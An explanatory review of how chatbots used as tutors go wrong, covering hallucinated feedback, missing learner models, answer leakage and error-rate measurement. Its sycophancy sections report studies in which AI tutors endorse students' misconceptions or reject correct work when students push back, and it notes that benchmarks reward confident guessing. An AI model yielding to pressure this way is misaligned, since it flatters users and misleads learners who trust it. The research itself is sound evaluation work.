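# Failures of general-purpose language models used as tutors, and how to correct them

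## What a tutor needs to know and what a chatbot lacks

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that writes a reply piece by piece from the text in front of it. A general-purpose chatbot is a language model that a company offers for any use, without a tutoring program, answer key or record of the learner. Students use chatbots as tutors, often with only a written instruction (a prompt) that tells the model to act as one. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that one prompt is now enough to produce a fluent conversational tutor, whereas the builders of earlier software had to write every rule by hand. They find that it is much harder to establish whether students learn from such a tutor.

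Chatbots used as tutors tend to make false statements, keep no dependable record of what the student knows, and give away answers that the student should have worked out. Older tutoring software had separate parts for supplying correct subject matter, tracking what the student knew, and deciding how much help to give.

### What the older tutoring programs contained

Ines is learning to solve linear equations, and her problem is 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16. The equation comes from Lynnette, an algebra tutor whose records Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, used to test language models. Ines multiplies only the first term in the brackets by 3 and writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16. She makes no further mistake: 6x + 2 = 16, then 6x = 14, then x = 7/3. The right answer is x = 1. (Putting 7/3 back into the original equation gives 24 on the left, not 16.)

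To help Ines, a tutor has to recognise that 6x + 4 is wrong, see where it came from, judge whether she always makes this error or slipped once, and decide whether to point it out, ask a question or wait. Intelligent tutoring systems, most of them older than language models, handle these tasks in separate parts. The domain model holds the correct solutions, valid steps and common errors. The learner model is a stored, updated estimate of what one student knows, skill by skill. The teaching policy is the rule for choosing the tutor's next move. In *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Mishra, McNamara and colleagues call these parts the expert model, student model and pedagogical model.

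Cognitive Tutor, a family of mathematics programs that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how the parts work together. Its domain model is a set of if-then rules. *New Potentials for Data-Driven Intelligent Tutoring System Development and Optimization* (Koedinger, Brunskill and colleagues, 2013) illustrates them with an equation very close to Ines's, 3(2x − 5) = 9. One rule multiplies out the brackets and gives 6x − 15 = 9. Another divides both sides by 3 and gives 2x − 5 = 3. A third reproduces a mistake, multiplying only the first term to give 6x − 5 = 9.

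Aleven (2010) explains in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that each time the student enters a line, the program runs its rules to generate every next step they allow. It accepts the line only if the line matches a correct step. If the line matches the rule for a known mistake, the student sees a message written for that mistake, such as "You need to multiply c by a also." The rules have to cover more than the textbook method. For 1/6 + 3/8, Aleven's demonstration tutor accepts 24, 48 and even 624 as the common denominator, because all of them work.

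The rules also serve as the list of skills in the learner model. After each right or wrong step, the program updates its estimate of the probability that the student has learned the rule behind that step, a method called knowledge tracing. In the 2013 example, the program estimates an 85% probability that the student has learned one of the two correct rules and a 45% probability for the other. The program uses such estimates to choose the next problem.

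Corbett (2002), in *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I*, describes a tutor that accepts a correct step without comment and turns a wrong one red. It does not explain mistakes at length, so that students have a chance to find them. Students who ask for help get hints in three stages: the goal, the general way to reach it, and what to do in this particular case. The final hint can give away the whole step, but according to Koedinger and Aleven (2021), in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, the program then makes sure that the same skill comes up again, so that the student has to show it without help.

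### Why so few people built them

Aleven cites estimates that this work took 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled labour for each hour of instruction. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need five to seven and a half years to produce fifty hours of algebra practice. Corbett's figure is lower, just over 100 hours per classroom hour across three middle-school courses, and it includes writing the textbook, training the teachers and evaluating the result. In *A New Paradigm for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Aleven, McLaren and colleagues (2009) estimate that authoring tools that let a teacher demonstrate solutions instead of programming rules reduced the ratio to 50 to 100 hours. They warn that projects differ too much in staff, subject and quality for such numbers to be precise.

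Programming is only part of the expense of building a tutor. Somebody also has to find out how students think, and experts are poor sources on this because they no longer notice much of what they do. In a geometry example from Koedinger and Aleven, researchers found from logs of student work that students had more trouble getting a length from an area than calculating the area, but only when the reversed formula required a difficult step such as a square root. When the researchers added practice at finding lengths from areas, for circles only, students learned more.

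Most of these programs also could not hold a conversation. Ines could enter a line or press a hint button, but she could not ask why the 4 needs multiplying too. Adak and colleagues note that AutoTutor, an early system that did teach through dialogue, also depended on handwritten content. People want to use chatbots because they can hold a conversation on any subject in the curriculum without anyone writing rules. A chatbot will discuss the 4 with Ines for as long as she likes.

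### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose Ines types her working into a chatbot. The model calculates its reply from its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account. According to *The context window* (2026), a University of New Mexico guide for teaching staff, the window may hold the current message, the conversation so far, instructions from the platform and any documents the software has retrieved. From this text the model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. When Ines answers, the model processes the whole conversation again with her new message at the end.

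Unlike Cognitive Tutor, this loop never compares a statement with a set of algebra rules. Current models often write out working before they reply, which catches many slips, but the same process produces the working. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that errors would arise even if the training text contained none. They start from the fact that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Any model can be used to test validity by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate is then roughly at least twice the rate at which this test misjudges statements. The test must often fail on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should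 get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty, so tuning models to do well on these benchmarks encourages them to guess.

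Unlike birthdays, algebra follows rules that a model can learn from examples, and the strong models of 2026 will solve Ines's equation without trouble. But models can still make mistakes on tasks with regular patterns. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. Judging Ines's line is also a different task from solving the equation, and a model can succeed at one and fail at the other.

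*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable people find these models, describes two further explanations. The first is a proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. This is of limited use for tutoring, because it doesn't show how often the errors fall on school algebra. The second, which matters more here, is that developers train models on human judgments of which replies are better, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. This training may make a chatbot more likely to agree with a student who is sure of 7/3. The paper also points to evidence that models carry signals of their own uncertainty that a remedy could use.

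Generating text one token at a time also affects what an error looks like. Each token has to fit the text before it, including text the model has just produced. In *Generative Large Language Models for Dialog-Based Tutoring* (2023), Nye, Mee and Core pointed out that one mistake can therefore lead to a very coherent case for a wrong answer, which they counted among the worst outcomes for a learner. When Cognitive Tutor's rules have a gap, it marks a correct step red, and an annoyed student or teacher will probably notice. A student who reads a fluent explanation of why 6x + 4 is correct has no similar reason to object.

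A chatbot also lacks a record of the student, because only the text of the conversation carries over from one turn to the next. Some models now have a context window of up to a million tokens, according to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude models. The same page warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, and that chat applications may drop the oldest text first. Software can also condense the early part of a long conversation into a summary. None of this produces a learner model. Twenty of Ines's past equations, if they are still in the window, are evidence about her, but the window may not contain any estimate of how likely she is to multiply out a bracket correctly. The model can make an estimate when asked, but it will make a new one each time, and the estimates may differ. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*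 (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models neither construct nor maintain a learner model, and that tutors built on them need a separate one.

Finally, a chatbot's teaching policy is whatever the prompt contains. An instruction such as "Act as a patient tutor and do not give the answer" is input text that makes some replies more likely than others, but it does not bind the model the way program code binds Cognitive Tutor. Mishra and colleagues stress that the same input can produce markedly different replies, so two students with the same error may get quite different help. By default, a chatbot also waits for a question and answers it. Nye and colleagues noted that expert tutors, unlike ChatGPT at the time, steer the conversation, ask more than they answer, and know from experience how students misunderstand the subject.

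### Three bad replies to Ines

Suppose the chatbot tells Ines, "Good work expanding the bracket. Your algebra is correct, so x = 7/3." This is a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. It would also be a hallucination if the chatbot gave the correct answer, x = 1, but told Ines that she went wrong in subtracting the 4 and the 2. She would then look for her mistake in the wrong place.

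Now suppose Ines turned 2(x + 5) = 14 into 2x + 5 = 14 last week, and made the same mistake in two other problems. The chatbot replies, "Just a small slip! Multiply the 4 by 3 as well. Now try 5x + 3 = 18." The correction is accurate, but Ines has now made this mistake four times, so it is a misconception rather than a slip. The new problem has no brackets, so it gives her practice in something she can already do. The chatbot fails because it has no dependable record of what she knows, and nobody could detect that from this one exchange.

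Or the chatbot writes, "Multiply both terms to get 6x + 12 − 2 = 16. Then 6x + 10 = 16, so 6x = 6 and x = 1." Every line is true, but Ines copies it out without doing any algebra. This is answer leakage, in which a tutor reveals the solution instead of helping the student find it. The alternative is scaffolding, partial help that lets a student take the next step without receiving the answer. For example, the chatbot could write, "You multiplied the 2x by 3. What else is inside the brackets?"

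These failures can occur separately, so fixing one does not fix the others. The full solution is accurate but poor teaching. A chatbot can also use a good teaching method and miss the student's mistake, as when it asks Ines a thoughtful question about how to simplify 6x + 4 − 2 but never mentions the missing 12. Adak and colleagues point out that solving and teaching are different goals, and that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer.

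Borchers and Shou saw something like this in tests of three models. They took 75 moments from sessions with Lynnette and had each model suggest what a human tutor should say next. A separate program judged whether the suggestions praised correct work and dealt with errors indirectly, as tutor training recommends. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model in late 2024, followed formatting instructions almost perfectly, yet only about 55% of its responses to errors passed, compared with about 68% for Llama3-8B, a far smaller model that sometimes produced garbled text. The margins of error overlap, so the small model may not have been better, but the test provides no evidence that the more capable model taught better.

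Researchers usually run randomized trials to find out whether any of this harms or helps learning. They assign students by chance to use the tutor or not, so that the groups differ beforehand only by luck. Trials report how far one group outscored the other in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely students' scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. In 2002, Corbett, one of Cognitive Tutor's developers, credited its step-by-step checking with a gain of 1 SD, which would move the same student to about the 84th percentile.

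## Measuring how often the tutor is wrong

Published error rates for language models used as tutors range from under 2% to over 50%. The rates depend on the model, the subject, the kind of question and what the researchers counted as a mistake, so an error rate measured on one course is a poor guide to the rate on another. Anyone who builds or buys a tutor has to measure it on the course where students will use it. They need to collect real student questions, define what counts as an error, ask the tutor each question several times, have people who teach the subject grade the replies, and report the error rate with its margin of uncertainty.

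### What counts as an error

The most obvious error is a wrong fact or answer, such as x = 7/3. A chatbot can also give a right answer with a wrong explanation. If it tells Ines that 6x = 6 becomes x = 1 when she subtracts 6 from both sides, the answer is correct, but next time she may subtract where she should divide. It can also misjudge her work by accepting an error such as 6x + 4, rejecting a correct line, blaming the wrong step, or taking back a sound correction when she insists.

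Errors in a tutor's final answers and errors made along the way should be counted separately, because a tutor can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025) had three people pose as students and ask five OpenAI models for help with 30 college algebra problems. The newest model was o1-preview, from September 2024. The final answer was right in 88.6% of the conversations, but only 56.6% were free of mistakes throughout. In roughly a third of the conversations, the model reached the right answer but made a mistake along the way. Reviewers rated 90% of the conversations as good tutoring, so a tutor's manner is a poor guide to its accuracy.

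A tutor's verdicts on student work are the hardest to grade consistently, so graders need a written rule. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of whether tutors treat different groups of students alike, has a rule that works well here. Under this rule, a tutor has recognised a mistake if it points the mistake out or asks a question aimed at it. "Can you go through your steps again?" does not count, because a tutor could ask that without having seen anything wrong. Turns in which the student made no mistake get a separate label.

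Figures for how often a tutor catches errors are easy to misread unless each turn is labeled for whether it followed a real mistake. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) reports on children who talked to Google's Gemini while solving programming tasks. Gemini correctly identified an error in 151 of 1,170 classroom turns, or 12.9%. Because the total includes turns with no error to find, this is not a detection rate, which would divide by only the turns that followed a real mistake. The paper's scheme for classifying errors is still worth copying, since it separates errors the tutor missed, errors it invented and errors it put in the wrong place.

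### From a sample to a rate

The test questions should come from the course, in the students' own wording and with their incorrect work included. Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant built on GPT-4 that served about 2,000 students in six computer science courses (*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*). Human graders reviewed 200 conversations from each course and judged most of the replies correct. A tutor with no users yet can be tested on questions from office hours, a class forum or old homework.

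Each question needs several runs because language models usually pick tokens partly by chance, so a tutor that answers correctly once may answer wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses questions that people find easy and checks whether a model is right on every repeat and on close variants of each question. This is much stricter than requiring one right answer in several tries. A tutor that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will almost certainly be right at least once in four tries, but it will be right all four times only about 66% of the time.

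Two teachers should then grade the replies without seeing each other's marks. Gupta's two reviewers read the same 30 conversations with o1-preview, and one found 73% of them entirely correct while the other found 50%. The report should include any such gap, because it shows how much the rate depends on the grader. Another language model can sort the replies first, but people have to check a sample of those it passes. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), GPT-5.2 graded tutoring replies and passed all 322 of its own that the final scoring counted as failures.

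If the teachers check 300 replies and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct replies in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. When a check finds no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies checked, so 100 correct replies rule out only rates above about 3%.

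If a tutor gets 1% of its replies wrong, a student who reads 40 replies has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. In a class of 30 students who each read 40 replies, about ten would see an error.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster on particular questions. Three hundred replies to ten questions are therefore much weaker evidence than one reply to each of 300 questions. Repeated runs show how consistently the tutor answers a question, but measuring how much of the course it can handle requires more questions.

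### Error rates in real courses

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) gives a clear example of bunching. In January 2024, 70 students at LMU Munich took a mock statistics exam with 38 exercises. The exam software sent each answer to GPT-4 with the lecturers' solution and showed the student GPT-4's feedback. An author who grades the real exam read all 2,389 feedback texts and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a beginner. A second author checked the flagged texts.

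They found errors in 167 texts, or 7.0%. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 8%, but two exercises produced 64 of the errors. In one, GPT-4 kept using a table that a later exercise had replaced. In the other, it read a yes-or-no variable, whether a household had children, as the number of children. Without those two exercises the rate would have been under 5%, so the rate on a different exam could easily fall outside the 6% to 8% range. The count is also more likely too low than too high, because nobody reread the unflagged texts.

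The errors mostly affected the students who needed the feedback. GPT-4 made a mistake in about 11% of its comments on wrong answers and in under 3% of its comments on right ones. Some mistakes were easy to spot. For example, GPT-4 marked ten students wrong for writing that each extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euros more holiday spending, because the lecturers' solution gave the figure as 30 cents. Other mistakes were well-written but false or incomplete explanations of a statistical concept, which a first-semester student is unlikely to catch.

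Law students seem to have met errors more often. In 2023 Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane tested SmartTest, a tutor built on GPT-4, in a criminal law course, and they describe the results in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. About 35 students took part in each of five rounds. The tutor had the teachers' questions and model answers, and instructions to guide students rather than give them the answers. In the three rounds on short problem scenarios, such as whether the accused is guilty of theft, 40% to 54% of conversations contained inaccurate, misleading or incorrect feedback. In the two rounds on short-answer questions, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, 6% to 27% did.

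The Munich figure is a rate per feedback text, while the Wollongong figure is a rate per conversation. At Munich's 7% per text, a conversation of ten replies would contain at least one error about half the time, so the law tutor may have been no worse per reply than the statistics tutor. The gap between scenarios and short answers within the law course is more informative. A theft scenario has several points to argue, and the tutor can go wrong on each, whereas a maximum sentence discount is a single fact to look up.

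Both tutors had the teachers' answers to work from. GPT-4 did much worse without them. In a 2023 trial in Turkish high schools, an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot answered practice problems correctly about half the time.

Alimardani and Jane also used newer models, including GPT-4.5 from 2025, to replay the exchanges on which the old model had failed. The newer models did not consistently do better, so upgrading may not fix a known fault. Because the test covered only those exchanges, it gives no overall error rate for the newer models.

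### Why models guess

Tutors sometimes state something false instead of saying they don't know, partly because the benchmark scoring described earlier rewards guessing over admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. For example, the instructions might be to answer only if more than 90% sure, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −9 for a wrong answer. A model that is 70% sure would then average 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know".

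The same scoring is useful for choosing between tutors. Suppose one tutor answers all of 100 questions and gets 92 right, while another answers 80, gets 79 right and declines the rest. On plain accuracy, the first tutor wins by 92 to 79. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first scores 92 − 72 = 20 and the second scores 79 − 9 = 70. How large the penalty should be depends on how much a false answer harms the student, which a teacher can judge better than a benchmark designer.

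Kalai and colleagues list other sources of error besides guessing, including mistakes in the training text, which matter in subjects full of popular misconceptions, and questions unlike anything in that text. Some models are also poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letters in a word, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is avoidable. A system that answers from a fixed list of checked questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though students would soon ask questions it couldn't answer.

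### Why a model that can solve the problem still misjudges the student

Models misjudge student work even on problems they can solve, and guessing explains these errors less well than it explains invented facts. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models from 2024 a set of 1,002 wrong solutions to school word problems and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54% of the solutions, and in 64% when it was also given the correct solution. Picking a step at random would have succeeded 18% of the time. On harder problems, GPT-4o found it in 39% without the correct solution and 44% with it. Llama 3.1-405B solves about 97% of the school problems from which the first set came, but without the correct solution it found the wrong step only half the time. Whether a model had solved a problem barely predicted whether it would find the student's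 mistake.

Part of the reason is that a student's working rarely matches the standard solution. One problem is to find how many kitchens a space station with three identical sections has. The standard solution takes three lines of arithmetic. The student writes six lines, calls the number of kitchens per section x, correctly finds x = 5, and forgets to multiply by 3. A model can solve the problem using any valid method, but to judge the student it has to follow a method it did not choose and notice where that method goes wrong. Most models did better when the researchers had them first rewrite the correct solution to follow the student's approach, and GPT-4o reached 49% on the harder set.

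This rewriting sometimes reached the right answer through invalid steps. In one problem, James will be 35 in five years, and Matt will then be twice his age. Asked for Matt's age now, the student writes 2(x + 5) = 35 instead of x + 5 = 70. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, gets the right answer, 65, when it works alone. When asked to correct the student's solution, it kept the faulty equation in another form, then made several invalid steps to reach 65. A tutor that did this would show the student false algebra as a correction.

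Logic proofs allow a stricter test, because a program can list every valid next step. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge a proposed next step in each of 516 half-finished proofs from an undergraduate course. The step could be the best one, valid but longer than necessary, or wrong. All seven models were nearly perfect at recognising the best steps. GPT-4.1 and o3, both released in 2025, called about 40% of the valid but longer steps wrong and accepted almost 30% of the wrong ones. Most of the other models made mainly one kind of error. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of wrong steps, whereas Llama 3.3 accepted only 6% but rejected 91% of the valid but longer ones.

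Telling the models the correct next step, the rule behind it or a colleague's assessment made almost no difference to these rates. Yasir and colleagues infer that the models compared the student's step with the expected one instead of checking whether it followed. Their figures may overstate the problem, because each model judged steps it had produced itself while playing the student, and a model is probably more likely to accept the kinds of mistake it makes. Whatever the exact rates, every one of these models would have got top marks on a test made up only of perfect answers, so the sample needs unusual but valid solutions as well as wrong ones.

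A student's step can need correction even when its result is valid, because the student may have used the wrong rule. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, 2026) describes tutors that praised such steps or repeated the wrong rule back to the student. Graders therefore have to check whether the tutor assessed the student's reason as well as the result.

### When the student insists

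Ines may also object that her notes have 6x + 4, and the chatbot then apologises and agrees. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. The model computes its reply from text that now includes her claim, and its training favours agreeable answers.

A student's guess affects a model's answer even when the student doesn't argue for it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, cites an experiment by Arvin in which wrong suggestions from simulated students made models' answers less accurate, with the largest drop in smaller models. Choi and Smith (2026) point out in *Where LLMs Fail* that students who already hold a misconception are therefore the most likely to receive misleading feedback. The Munich exam shows a similar pattern without sycophancy, since GPT-4 made mistakes more often on wrong answers.

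A reasoned argument misleads a model much more than a bare claim. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, October 2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven tries. A note stating a wrong answer, placed just before the model replied, raised its error rate to about 22%. A persuasive but false argument placed ahead of the question raised it from 1% to 67%. Attributing the note to an authority added at least 10 percentage points. A student who explains why the 4 stays as it is could therefore sway a tutor's verdict more than one who only repeats the claim.

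Kasneci and Kasneci tested whether tutors give way when a student pushes back, using conversations built around 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. A simulated student stated the misconception, the tutor replied, the student pushed back, and the researchers scored the tutor's next reply. Two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each gave way in about 14% of conversations, but under different kinds of pressure.

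| Student's pressure | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced jargon that does not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Says that notes or a teacher agree | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The 14% is probably too low. Two language models graded the replies, and people settled every case on which the models disagreed. People also checked 98 replies on which the models had agreed, and changed ten from pass to fail. If the same proportion held across all the replies on which the models agreed, the true rate would be above 20%. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor is sometimes right to yield, for example to a teacher's preferred notation, or to soften a correction for a discouraged student. They therefore count only replies that endorse the misconception or substantially blur the correction.

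### What has improved by late 2026

The best recent evidence on current models comes from an engineering course. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in October 2026 on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. A typical problem shows a drawing and asks for the force in one bar. The researchers checked every solution by two independent methods.

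Models have become much better at solving problems. The researchers cite an earlier evaluation in which GPT-4 correctly answered 14% of the statics questions on a civil engineering exam. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of the truss problems, also in statics, and five other models solved more than 90%. The exams differ, so the two numbers don't measure progress exactly, but the choice of questions alone can't explain the difference.

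The models also did well at finding mistakes. When the researchers planted a single error in a worked solution and had the student ask, "Is my work correct?", the models named the faulty step in 90% to 100% of cases. This version of the task was easy, though, because the solutions were typed with numbered steps and the planted error was nearly always in step 1 or step 2. Real homework is often a photograph of handwriting with missing steps and several mistakes.

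The models differed most when the solution was correct but the student claimed that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and demanded to know where the mistake was.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed despite the student's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
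| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly as many problems as GPT-6 Astra but rejected correct work far more often. To rule out inability to solve the problem as the cause, Apostolakis and colleagues looked only at problems that a model had solved itself. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution on 1.6% of these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.5%, and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, on half. Google's models have clearly improved between versions, but a school that picks a cheaper or older model may still get one that tells students their correct solutions are wrong.

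Most models also defended textbook solutions more firmly than solutions to problems the researchers had written. The gap was 19 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suggest this may be because the textbook problems were familiar from the training text, but they did not test it. If they are right, a teacher who tries out a tutor on textbook exercises will get too favourable a result.

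The researchers never asked about correct work in a neutral tone, so some rejections may come from a general readiness to find fault rather than from pressure. Anyone repeating the test should show the tutor the same correct solution with and without pressure, and should also vary the wording of the pressure. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" led Gemini 3.1 Pro to change under 1% of its correct answers, yet the same model rejected a quarter of the correct truss solutions. *Known Good, Known Bad* uses a subtler prompt, in which the student mentions that a teaching assistant found something wrong but doesn't say what. A good reply would keep to the evidence and ask what the teaching assistant saw.

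Apostolakis and colleagues ran each problem only once per model because the whole test cost about $2,000 in fees, or roughly $150 per model. A school testing a single tutor could therefore ask every question five times for under $1,000. The researchers' software checked each verdict against a stored answer but did not grade the explanations. The slow part is having teachers read those explanations, which is necessary to find right answers that come with a wrong reason.

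## What wrong answers do to learners

Whether a teacher can accept a tutor that is wrong 1% or 7% of the time depends on how wrong replies affect students. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving learners errors, and the results conflict. In one experiment, learners who saw an error solved the affected problems at most half as often as learners who didn't. In another, learners whose feedback was wrong every time still improved more than learners who got no feedback.

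### Errors that learners did not catch

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the lesson's topic. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), the 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems in a setting much like an online course. They could consult the chatbot as often as they liked, and they also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

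These conditions were more favorable than real ones, since students at home get no bonus and often have no second source open. Even so, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who saw errors answered 25% to 30% of the practice problems correctly on average, compared with 60% to 66% for those who saw none. Some people may have noticed an error without pressing the button, but the low scores suggest that most believed what they read. The experiment was only partly randomized, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap, though probably not for 30 points or more. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered people's confidence in their own ability.

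Participants missed the errors partly because of how they decided what to check. Many compared the reply with what they already knew and looked no further if the two agreed. This works for someone who knows the subject, but not for Ines, who believes that 3(2x + 4) is 6x + 4. If the chatbot gives the same answer, she has no reason to open the textbook. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors.

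People with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. When errors occurred, practice scores fell further for women and for people who knew less about the subject beforehand. Tiffany Li, who led the work, suggests that instructors keep such a chatbot away from students who are first learning a concept and introduce it later, for example when they revise for a test.

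Telling students to look for errors helps, but many still miss some. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power-engineering course in which 30 students had to find three mistakes in a solution by ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in late 2024. Eleven students found all three and seven found none. On average, students found 56% of the mistakes. One student solved the problem alone first, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and then didn't know how to proceed.

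### Wrong feedback that still helped

The first evidence that wrong explanations might do little damage came from experiments with GPT-4 by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), reported in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Participants practised high-school mathematics problems, then took a test on similar new questions without help. During practice, one group saw only the correct answer to each problem, another saw a correct explanation written by the model, and a third saw an explanation with arithmetic errors and a wrong final answer. Learners who saw the incorrect explanations gained more than those who saw only the answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

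An earlier experiment in the same series, with 1,200 participants, helps to explain this. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations raised test scores because learners adopted the strategies they were shown. An explanation with an arithmetic slip can still show a sound strategy. If a tutor multiplies out Ines's bracket correctly, reaches 6x + 10 = 16 and then mistakenly writes 6x = 5, it has still shown her the step she was missing, whereas a tutor that approves 6x + 4 has taught her the wrong rule.

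Two years later, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who each worked on twelve problems on an adaptive mathematics platform. Three groups received feedback messages written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. The fourth group received no feedback. The group with accurate feedback and the group with errors in every message both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback.

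Steinbach and colleagues think the learners in the 100% group learned because they noticed that something was wrong with the feedback and thought harder about the mathematics to work out what it was. These learners spent more time on the task and reported more confusion than the group without feedback, and learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate.

The test was weak, however. In each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after practice. Repetition alone can't explain the result, because the group without feedback also saw the questions twice. But a learner may answer a familiar question correctly and still be unable to solve a new one. Each learner could score only 0, 1 or 2 per lesson, and each group had about 63 people, so chance could shift the averages a good deal. The experiment also did not follow the learners over the longer term.

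The group with errors in half its feedback matters most to anyone choosing a tutor, because a real tutor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Steinbach and colleagues report significant gains for the groups with errors in 0% and 100% of their feedback, but not for this one. If harm grew with the number of errors, this group's gains should have fallen between those of the other two. Perhaps learners got enough correct feedback to keep trusting the incorrect feedback. With groups this small, the result could also be due to chance.

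### Why the experiments disagree

The visibility of the error probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else. A learner who gets nonsense twelve times in a row will start to doubt the source, whereas the participants in Li's statistics lesson saw an error among replies that looked competent. Students' own reports support this. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students notice invented references and wrong facts, which they can look up, but tend to miss flawed reasoning. Students can report only the errors they know about, so the true share of missed errors is probably higher. Herklotz and colleagues found both kinds of error in the Munich statistics exam.

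If people check a source less when it has usually been right, then the more accurate a tutor is, the more likely learners are to miss each error it still makes. Neither experiment tested this directly.

Prior knowledge affects whether a learner notices an error. In Steinbach's experiment, learners who knew more at the start were better at rating false feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much they gained. In Li's experiment, people who knew less lost more. The results are consistent on detection but differ on learning, perhaps because Li's participants could carry an unnoticed error straight into their practice answers.

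It also matters whether the learner sees the right answer. In Kumar's first experiment, every learner saw it during practice, with or without an explanation. If the second experiment did the same, an explanation that ended in the wrong number would have appeared next to the right one, and the mismatch would have exposed the error. Learners also learn much from the correct answer alone. In an online experiment with learners who knew little of the subject, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that explaining the correct answer did not reliably improve learning over just showing it, even though participants rated the explanations as more effective. For such learners, a poor explanation beside a correct answer may do little harm.

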